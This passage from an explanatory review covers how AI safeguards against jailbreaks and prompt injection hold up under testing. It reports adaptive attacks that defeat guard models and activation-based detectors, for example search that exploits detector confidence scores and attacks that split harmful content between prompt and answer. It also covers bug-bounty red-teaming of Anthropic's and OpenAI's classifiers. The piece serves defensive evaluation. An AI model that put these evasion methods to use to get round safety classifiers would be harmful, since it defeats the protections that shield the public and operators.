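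Attackers can also make a guard block harmless content. Shi and colleagues made imperceptible changes to ordinary pictures so that guard models for images and text would reject them regardless of the user's accompanying text. With full access to four guard models, they succeeded 78% to 84% of the time. If such pictures spread online, guards would block normal requests that included them. A refusal rate measured on ordinary traffic does not measure this risk.

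### Twelve defenses retested

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at USENIX Security 2026, tested whether text defenses had repeated the mistakes of the image defenses. The 12 defenses fall into four groups:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the instructions around the input. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after that material, and RPO adds a prompt optimized against known attacks.
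- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the language model itself on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, and so guard wrappers in the strict sense.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that a planted instruction should disturb. MELON, for instance, runs the model again with a different task and checks whether it still takes the same actions.

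Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search guided by a language model, and human attackers. The researchers chose the methods they expected to work best against each defense. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the reinforcement learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each task.

The table shows results on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles messages, calendars and travel bookings. The static attack is the fixed text that comes with AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

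| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
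| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

With Gemini, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. But with PIGuard, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defense. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion as much and gave less protection. The detectors also did little to slow the search, which typically needed 13 queries to succeed without a defense and between 21 and 46 with a detector.

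The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini with no defense, so even a wrapper that did nothing would have got a perfect score in a static test. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against the same unprotected model.

Other defenses failed as badly. MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded every time against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every trial. Like the image networks adversarially trained on weak attacks, the trained defenses had learned to resist a fixed set of examples, and a new search found others that worked.

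MELON depended partly on the attacker not knowing how it worked. On an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. The 95% figure is the better measure of MELON's security because, under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defense should hold even when the attacker knows how it works.

Combining filters did not solve the problem either, which matches what Warren He and colleagues found for image detectors in 2017. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers. Their study leaves out defenses in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material. In most of their scenarios, text that arrives after the plan is complete cannot add the action the attacker wants. This design protects the agent without having to recognize attacks, but it suits only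 tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

### What the access allowed

After each attempt, the search received the detector's confidence score as well as its decision. An attacker can use the score to see whether a failed attempt came close, which a bare refusal does not reveal. An operator can keep the score private, limit the number of attempts and close suspicious accounts. The study therefore established that someone with this feedback could defeat the detectors, but not how long an outsider would need to defeat a monitored service. Nasr and colleagues say they were not trying to measure difficulty.

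Keeping the score private protects Model Armor, which is proprietary, better than the other three detectors. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are open models, so an attacker can run a copy and read its scores.

The tests of all four detectors also dealt with prompt injection. An instruction to send an email may be harmless in one message and malicious in another, so it is hard for a detector to judge without context. A question about making a weapon is easier to recognize by its subject. The 90% figures therefore do not show how well filters for dangerous subjects would work, including the classifiers that frontier developers build for their own models.

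### People against the search

More than 500 people took part in the attack competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission but did not know whether a defense was in place.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares many people's combined results with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

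Participants broke every combination, but some only rarely. In the published results for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 3% of submissions succeeded, with or without a defense. Some success rates were higher with a defense than without one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9% without it. A filter that only blocks text should not make attacks easier, so the participants or their effort probably differed between the two challenges. The competition is good evidence that people can get past these defenses, but its success rates don't reliably measure how much each defense helps.

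### What changes when the input is text

An evaluator can run PGD against an image classifier and expect a reasonably strong attack with little computation. No such tool exists for text, where a small change of wording can alter a model's behavior in ways that its gradient does not predict. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable, and used such an attack against only one of the 12 defenses. GCG, a gradient attack on text, takes 256,000 queries at its standard settings (500 steps of 512 queries each) to compute a string of 20 tokens.

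Researchers have no agreed measure of distance between texts, so they also cannot use the warning signs that depend on changing or removing the limit ε. Erase-and-check can offer a guarantee only because it defines its own distance.

One of the 2018 warning signs, an attacker with more information doing worse than one with less, appeared again in the competition. People who saw no detector scores succeeded on combinations where the search, which had those scores, had failed. The search was therefore not close to the strongest possible attack, and its 47% success rate against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini should not count as 53% robustness. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise that success rate.

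In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Devina Jain, Hartmann and Li measured the effect of repeated attempts on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A language model attacked agents in 21 scenarios and could change its approach after each response. Success rates were 0% to 1% when only the first attempt counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 attempts. The pooled results of three attacking models included up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone.

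These rates are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported. The newer models may be more robust, but the attacker also had 15 attempts instead of 800, so the two studies do not show how much the models improved. Models with similar overall rates could also differ widely in a single scenario. Attacks on Opus and GPT-5.4 succeeded 8.3% and 11.1% of the time overall, but 60% and 7% of the time in one scenario.

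### White-box tests of guard models

Lee and colleagues proposed a detector called LADE and, unlike many developers, attacked it themselves with full knowledge of how it works. LADE has no separate guard model. It reads the probabilities that the protected model gives to possible first tokens of its reply, and keeps the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless questions. These form a list of numbers x(q) for each question q. LADE then measures the average distance from x(q) to the five most similar harmful questions in a stored collection:

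d(q) = (1/5) · Σ ‖x(q) − xⱼ‖

It blocks the question if d(q) is below a threshold.

The test used 50 harmful prompts and Llama 3 8B as the protected model. The attack budget for every detector was 200 steps with 128 candidates per step. The table shows how many attacked prompts each detector still recognized, first with ordinary GCG and then with an attack adapted to that detector.

| Detector | Recognized, ordinary GCG | Recognized, adaptive attack |
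|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61% | 0 of 50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92% | 0 of 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 1 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 11 of 50 |
| LADE | 100% | 24 of 50 |

Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's advantage to the conflict it creates for an attacker. A separate guard model has no influence on the main model's answer, so the attacker can attack the two more or less independently. LADE reads the same probabilities that the main model uses to begin its reply, so the attacker has to make those probabilities look harmless while still getting a harmful answer.

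The explanation is plausible, but 24 of 50 is an upper bound, and probably a loose one, because the attack used only a tenth of GCG's standard budget of 256,000 queries. Another experiment in the same paper also produced a lower figure for the original LADE. Lee and colleagues extended LADE with examples of prompts that had evaded it, then attacked the extended version. The extended version still recognized 48% of the attacked prompts, but the original recognized only 24%. The extension also raised the share of harmless questions that LADE blocked from 2.2% to 5.4%. The original already blocked 3% to 14% of questions about health, depending on the protected model.

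All these figures count detections. They do not show how many of the undetected prompts produced a harmful answer.

### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield, another defense that reads the protected model's internal activations, uses them to compute two scores. One measures how much the prompt resembles harmful requests, and the other how much it resembles known jailbreaks. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for an adaptive attack they ran on Llama 3 8B, but they did not describe the attack in detail or publish its code.

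Derya and Sunar tested JBShield on the same model, with full access to both the model and the defense and up to 600 steps per prompt. Their first adapted attack succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, so an evaluator who stopped there would have mostly confirmed the original claim. After two rounds of improvement, the attack succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts, or 53.4% of the 88 for which it produced a candidate. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples gave success rates from 43.6% to 64.1%. A second part of JBShield, which adjusts the model's activations when it detects a problem, lowered the rate from 53.4% to 30.7%.

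JBShield has this weakness because it flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so a prompt passes if either one is low. Carlini and Wagner's eleven-label construction had exposed a similar problem in image detectors, where a single search could fool both the classifier and the detector.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It takes 15 measurements across three layers of the model and the last five tokens of the prompt, and flags the prompt if those measurements are unusual for both harmless and openly harmful requests. Openly harmful requests pass because the model should refuse them itself. RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. Two new attacks designed for RTV, with full access, succeeded at most 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps.

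Two details make the 7% less reassuring. RTV's threshold allows it to flag about 5% of legitimate prompts, a hundred times the refusal rate Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers. RTV also missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, an older attack not designed to evade it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 42% counts all missed detections, while the 7% counts only attacks that also produced a harmful answer. But an adaptive attack should do at least as well as a non-adaptive one, and in 2022 Croce and colleagues treated the opposite result as a sign of a weak test. JBShield's developers had also reported that their own adaptive attack failed.

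### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Image researchers can check a classifier's label against the true one, but jailbreak evaluators mostly rely on automated judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliable these judges are. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human raters found only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%.

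Four other judges rated the same answers, including Llama Guard 3, which operators also use as a guard. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy depended on the attack and on the model that wrote the answer. For example, one judge correctly rated 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Combining the judges' votes did not help much because they often made the same mistakes.

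The sample was unusually hard because it contained only answers that one judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to these disputed answers. The study also could not count harmful answers that the first judge had missed.

False alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts will get about ten apparent successes even if every answer is harmless. The study corrected for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. For example, a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 40% give a corrected rate of 36%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

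When an automated judge counts failed attacks as successes, it makes a language-model defense look weaker than it is, whereas the weak attacks used on image defenses made them look too strong. This error is less likely in the AgentDojo results, because the software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, and Nasr and colleagues also verified their attacks by hand. Derya and Sunar used one automated judge to measure attack success rates of 53.4% against JBShield and 7% against RTV, so both figures could be too high.

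### Limits in principle

*LLM Censorship* (2023), by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, argues that no filter can be complete, however well its developers train it. Language models can write and follow programs, and no general procedure can decide what every possible program will do, so no filter can decide whether every possible output has a forbidden meaning. The paper also argues that a knowledgeable user might assemble a forbidden answer from parts that are each permissible.

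The first argument assumes that a filter must classify every output correctly, whatever its length. A real filter can reject whatever it can't interpret, though it will then refuse more often. The second argument assumes that the filter checks each part separately and that the user knows which parts to ask for. A filter that checks more of a user's requests together is more likely to detect the attack, but other people may request the same parts for harmless reasons. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and supplement detection with access controls and limits on damage.

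Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some language models have harmful prompts that a filter cannot tell apart from harmless ones if it uses less computation than the model. The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that certain puzzles take a minimum amount of time to solve, which the model has and the filter does not. They also described a setting in which filtering the output is computationally infeasible.

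The theorem shows that such models and prompts exist, but it doesn't estimate how often a practical filter will fail. An operator could also avoid meeting its assumptions by giving the filter as much computation as the model, which would roughly double the computation for every request. Guard models with 86 million parameters use far less computation than the models they protect.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter with no access to the model's internals cannot guarantee safety. This conclusion does not apply to JBShield and RTV, which have that access. The successful attacks on JBShield exploited a weakness in its decision rule that its developers could have found by testing.

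## 2025 to early 2026: classifiers around frontier models, as tested by their developers

Companies that develop frontier models want guard wrappers mainly for a few subjects where a detailed answer could help someone cause mass harm, such as chemical and biological weapons. Their wrappers have a narrower job than an open guard model, which may have to enforce many policies for many operators. The companies can also train large classifiers, watch accounts for abuse and pay people to attack the finished system. Their wrappers may therefore hold up better than open ones.

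*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on stopping universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on nearly every question. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions and could not check them, so one lucky answer would be of little use. A universal jailbreak would in effect leave the model unguarded.

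### A constitution and two classifiers

The "constitution" in Anthropic's system is a list of forbidden and permitted subjects in plain English. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers on all the listed subjects, and another model removes any refusals. The developers then make more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add harmless conversations. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new data.

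The permitted subjects matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry tends to flag all chemistry as harmful. The developers would then have to raise its threshold to avoid blocking students, and more attacks would get through. Sharma and colleagues found that including the permitted subjects improved robustness by more than 40%.

They trained two classifiers on this data by fine-tuning language models. The input classifier checks the user's prompt and also blocks attempts to set up a code for the answer. The output classifier checks the answer without the prompt. It scores the answer after every token, so the system can show the answer as the model writes it and stop partway through.

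Let sₜ be the output classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. Training compares this estimate with the correct label at every token. But in use, a single score above the threshold ends the answer, whatever the later scores would have been. The developers therefore gradually replaced sₜ during training with the highest score so far:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

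The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Suppose the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. At the third token, p is 0.2 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end, so by the end a brief high score on a harmless answer counts as a mistake. Training on the maximum from the beginning was unstable because only the highest-scoring token affected the model's weights.

An output classifier can also correctly flag a harmful answer too late. In an automated test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system released harmful information before stopping the answer in 1.17% of cases.

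### The bounty on the prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty. It invited 405 people from 800 applications, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Anthropic described the system's architecture to participants and gave them ten forbidden questions. It paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the reported strategy got the system to answer, and $95,000 in total.

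An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it got at least half of that model's average score. Participants could learn which of their answers had passed and resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' own estimates.

None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions. Nine got answers to more than six at the half-detail standard. When the grader required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report got answers to more than five, and the best participant got answers to six with all their reports combined. Only four reports got a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

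An apparent universal jailbreak in one report succeeded because of a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

The grader was also easy to exploit. Many of the best-scoring answers were very long, or covered a related harmless subject and happened to contain the words the grader checked for. Sharma and colleagues judged that these answers would help an attacker much less than their scores suggested. These grading errors made the defense look weaker than it was, as did the errors of the automated judges used with open models.

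A more serious limitation was that the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its resistance to thousands of hours of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a system that people would be willing to use would hold up.

To estimate what partial protection is worth, Sharma and colleagues imagined a weapons process with many steps that must all succeed. They gave an attacker a 95% chance of completing a step with a detailed answer and a 50% chance with a partial one. The best participant had got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed detailed answers for 60% of steps and partial ones for the rest. The average chance per step is then

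0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing each step is 0.95 with the unguarded model and 0.77 with the guarded one. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing all of them is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) without the guard and about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰) with it. The difference is so large because the calculation assumes the attacker can't retry a failed step. As the paper acknowledges, a real attacker could ask again or change the plan, so the calculation is an illustration and not an estimate of risk.

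### A usable version and a public demonstration

The developers then built a version to block chemical weapons content that needed less compute, using smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. The paper reports only automated tests of this version. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

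The prompts included types of attack left out of the classifiers' training, which makes the test harder, but the test set was still static. The developers had also used the jailbreak prompts to choose the classifiers' two thresholds, picking the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping refusals on other conversations under set limits. Choosing two numbers this way probably inflated the result only slightly, but a separate set of attacks would have removed the doubt.

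Refusals rose only slightly on average, but they rose more for some users. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions. They blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science problems, but only 1.5% of the easier ones in MMLU, another collection. Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer questions, which suggests that the small ones were too weak at advanced chemistry.

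Sharma and colleagues also tested attack prompts from the bounty, which succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The success rate was lower still against an improved version of the classifiers, which would have refused only 1.74% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues warned that the success rate against the improved version might not be representative, because the participants had never attacked it.

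In February 2025, Anthropic put a system of this kind online for a week and invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people passed at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

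The demonstration took about as many hours as the prototype's bounty and had a different result, but the two tests are hard to compare. Two conditions in the demonstration favored the attackers. Participants learned immediately from a grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so everyone was attacking the same defense. In normal operation, it could have retrained the classifiers on new attacks and investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

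The grader had faults here as well. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and about 10% for one question. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two participants who had stopped one question short of the end.

### Reading the answer together with the question

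*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026; presented at ICLR 2026) described the successor. Further tests had shown that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. The input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier checked only the answer, so an exchange could be harmful even though each half looked harmless by itself.

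Such attacks often make the model less capable. On a set of GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly in normal use, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The lost capability limits the harm from an attack, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes. The developers' existing input classifier worked well in this role, so they did not need to train a new model. But it was larger than the output classifier it replaced, and running it on every answer increased the safeguards' compute use by 50%.

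To reduce the cost, they arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block. A false alarm in the first stage costs some computing time but does not affect the user, so the developers can set its threshold low. In their cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. For each unit of cost that the large classifier would need to check everything, the cascade needs about

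0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

In a cascade, the second classifier receives only the exchanges that the first one flags, so it can correct the first one's false alarms but not its misses. An attacker therefore has to evade just the first classifier, which uses less compute.

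### Probes on the model's activations

Since the small classifier accounted for most of the remaining cost, the developers replaced it with a linear probe. While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ contains the activations at token t, and a higher zₜ means that the exchange looks more harmful. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

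A probe can easily react to a single odd token, so during training they averaged its scores over the last 16 tokens. The deployed version instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

They also changed how much each token counts in training. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but most of a harmful exchange may be harmless text. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to see harm in an ordinary opening paragraph. They instead weighted the error at token t by

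exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ⱼ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. If three tokens have averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule concentrates the penalty on the false alarm.

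The probe and the larger classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then computes

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

and blocks the exchange if the result is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold were 0, the probe gave a score of 2 and the classifier gave −3. The final score would be 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the user would get the answer. If the classifier had given −1, the result would be 0.65 and the system would block it.

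The table compares the four systems by cost and by the share of production traffic they refused.

| System | Computing cost, old system = 100 | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system refused one query in 2,000 (0.05%) during a month-long trial on traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this rate as 87% lower than the first system's, which was 0.38% in the 2025 paper. It is about a third lower than the rate of the old design as rebuilt for the 2026 study, and the exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the production system. The large savings are in compute, since Anthropic says the system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

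### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI had already deployed a two-stage wrapper in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that checks only whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model assigns it to a category of biological risk and determines whether the user may see it. The two stages check user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. Anthropic's first stage looks for harmful exchanges, whereas OpenAI's looks for a subject, which is easier to recognize but includes much harmless material.

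OpenAI published each tier's precision and its recall, the share of relevant content that it catches.

| Tier | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology classifier | Examples resembling ordinary traffic | 96% | 74% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases labeled by biologists | 84% | 65% |

The second test was deliberately hard, and some of its examples were jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitor's recall on ordinary requests could therefore be much higher than 84%. But neither figure shows how a tier would do against someone working to get past it, because this test was static and the biology classifier's test represented normal traffic. The two figures also can't be multiplied to give the recall of the whole wrapper, since they were measured on different material.

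People also attacked the complete system before release. Sixteen experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, and 16 of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that the content was allowed. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had access to the monitor's written reasoning from OpenAI, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all seven, but measuring how much the patches improved the system would require new attacks.

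OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release, and relied on account bans, a bug bounty and quick repairs to limit the damage. During two days of the expert tests, it sent the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, and reviewers banned every active tester. Most jailbreak studies leave out account enforcement, so this is useful evidence, although the testers were not trying to avoid a ban.

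By July 2026, OpenAI had also added classifiers that read activations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that these can interrupt an answer during generation in the two larger models of that family. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. As with BaRT, the computing time shows the effort put into the attacks, not their quality. The new safeguards against cyberattacks blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but OpenAI acknowledged that they would also hinder some harmless users.

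### How much the vulnerability counts can show

Anthropic's bounty programs produced the most detailed public figures on how well such wrappers withstand human attackers. For each of the four systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They divided each count by the number of queries, because some systems were tested much more than others.

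They gave no confidence intervals for these rates. The 95% intervals in the table are a separate calculation from their counts.

| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
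| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The calculation treats vulnerabilities as rare events that occur independently and at a constant rate. If m is the expected number, the Poisson formula gives the probability of finding exactly k:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ · mᵏ / k!

The upper end of the interval is the value of m at which a count as low as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance. For the production system, the observed count is 1, so the upper end solves

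e⁻ᵐ · (1 + m) = 0.025

which gives m ≈ 5.57. The lower end is the value at which a count of 1 or more would have a 2.5% chance, and it is about 0.025. Dividing both by 198 converts them to rates per thousand queries.

All four intervals overlap. The production system's measured rate is about a quarter of the old system's, but the data are also compatible with no improvement. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average. If the two systems were equally strong, the production system would do at least this well about 15% of the time, given 14 vulnerabilities between them.

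The evidence for reading the prompt and answer together is somewhat better. The three newer systems all do this, and they had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favorable to the newer systems would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. This is suggestive, but the comparison groups three different systems after the results were known.

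Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because queries from people who adapt are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, so the thousandth query is more likely to succeed than the first. Someone who uses 5,000 queries to refine one idea has made something closer to one attempt than to 5,000, and a single skilled participant can determine the result of a whole round. Several vulnerabilities may also be variations on one discovery.

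The rate per query can also change while the system stays the same, because it falls when participants send more queries that have almost no chance of working. Cunningham and colleagues tried to limit this by counting only users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, which removed people using the free access for other purposes. They could not remove the useless queries sent by people who were trying to attack the system.

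An attacker who has found a working strategy can reuse it until the company notices, so a rate of 0.005 per thousand does not mean that an attacker has a one in 200,000 chance of success. The effort needed to find a working strategy is a more useful measure. For the production system's one vulnerability, it was 30 hours by the finder's own account. The paper notes that this is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, but a minimum based on one discovery time tends to be longer than a minimum based on 13, even if the systems are equally strong.

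### Different rounds, different conditions

The rules also changed during the four rounds, and counts cannot correct for that. For the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, removed the credit limit on queries, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It kept these changes for the production system. Most of them should have helped attackers, so the newer systems may be better than they appear from their rates. But removing the credit limit may have encouraged more queries and lowered the rate.

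The guarded models differed too. Cunningham and colleagues argued that this mattered little, because the 2025 study had found that robustness depended mostly on the classifiers. Their argument is reasonable if the models differ only slightly, but newer models may also refuse more attacks on their own.

The paper also uses different standards for universal jailbreaks. Four attacks on the old system and one on the exchange classifier got answers to every question with half the detail of an unguarded model's. For the cascade, the paper reports only that no attack from the bounty got answers to every question with detail similar to an unguarded model's, which is a harder standard for an attacker to meet. For the production system, the standard is again half the detail, and no attack met it.

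The case for the probe rests partly on weaker evidence. In the comparisons that led to the final design, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier human attacks. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and combining the two did better than either alone. They chose attackers whose work was not in the training data, but those people had been attacking other systems, so the test had the same flaw as the 2017 experiments in which attackers did not know about the image filter.

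They also chose the weights for each combination to minimize the attack success rate on the test set. This tuning can't explain much of the advantage, because it set only one number per pair of classifiers, and equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The absolute attack success rates are still likely to be too low.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activations than over its final answer. The recorded attacks cannot establish this, since none of the attackers was trying to fool a probe. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield shows that defenses based on activations can fail against an attacker with full access. Claude's users do not have that access, so the bounty on the production system is a fairer test of what they could do. It exposed the probe to 1,736 hours of attacks by people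 who could adapt.

### Better tests than the image defenses had

Most early image papers did not test the complete defense against people who could adapt their attacks. Anthropic paid people to break the whole system, and in the 2025 bounty it described the architecture to them first. Participants could change their approach after every refusal and had a financial reason to keep going.

Attacking the whole system also exposed faults outside the classifiers, such as the one that let 128 tokens leak in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that software errors also created effective jailbreaks during later development, and they treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement. Both Anthropic papers also give refusal rates on real traffic.

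Anthropic also reported the universal jailbreak found during its public demonstration, and OpenAI reported the seven that the UK institute found.

The bounties still left out some attackers. Participants could not see the classifiers' weights or scores, which is realistic for a service that outsiders can only query, but most also worked by hand and for limited prizes. According to a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The five vulnerabilities found in 569,000 queries therefore reflect only the efforts of the bounty's participants, and more capable attackers had already done better.

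## 2026: what outside tests of deployed safeguards found

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own safeguards with their own questions and rules, so their results can't show whose safeguards are stronger. In 2026, outside groups ran the same attacks on models from several companies, using the interfaces that paying customers use. Attacks through these interfaces test all of a company's safeguards together but seldom reveal which one stopped an attack.

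### One set of attacks, four companies

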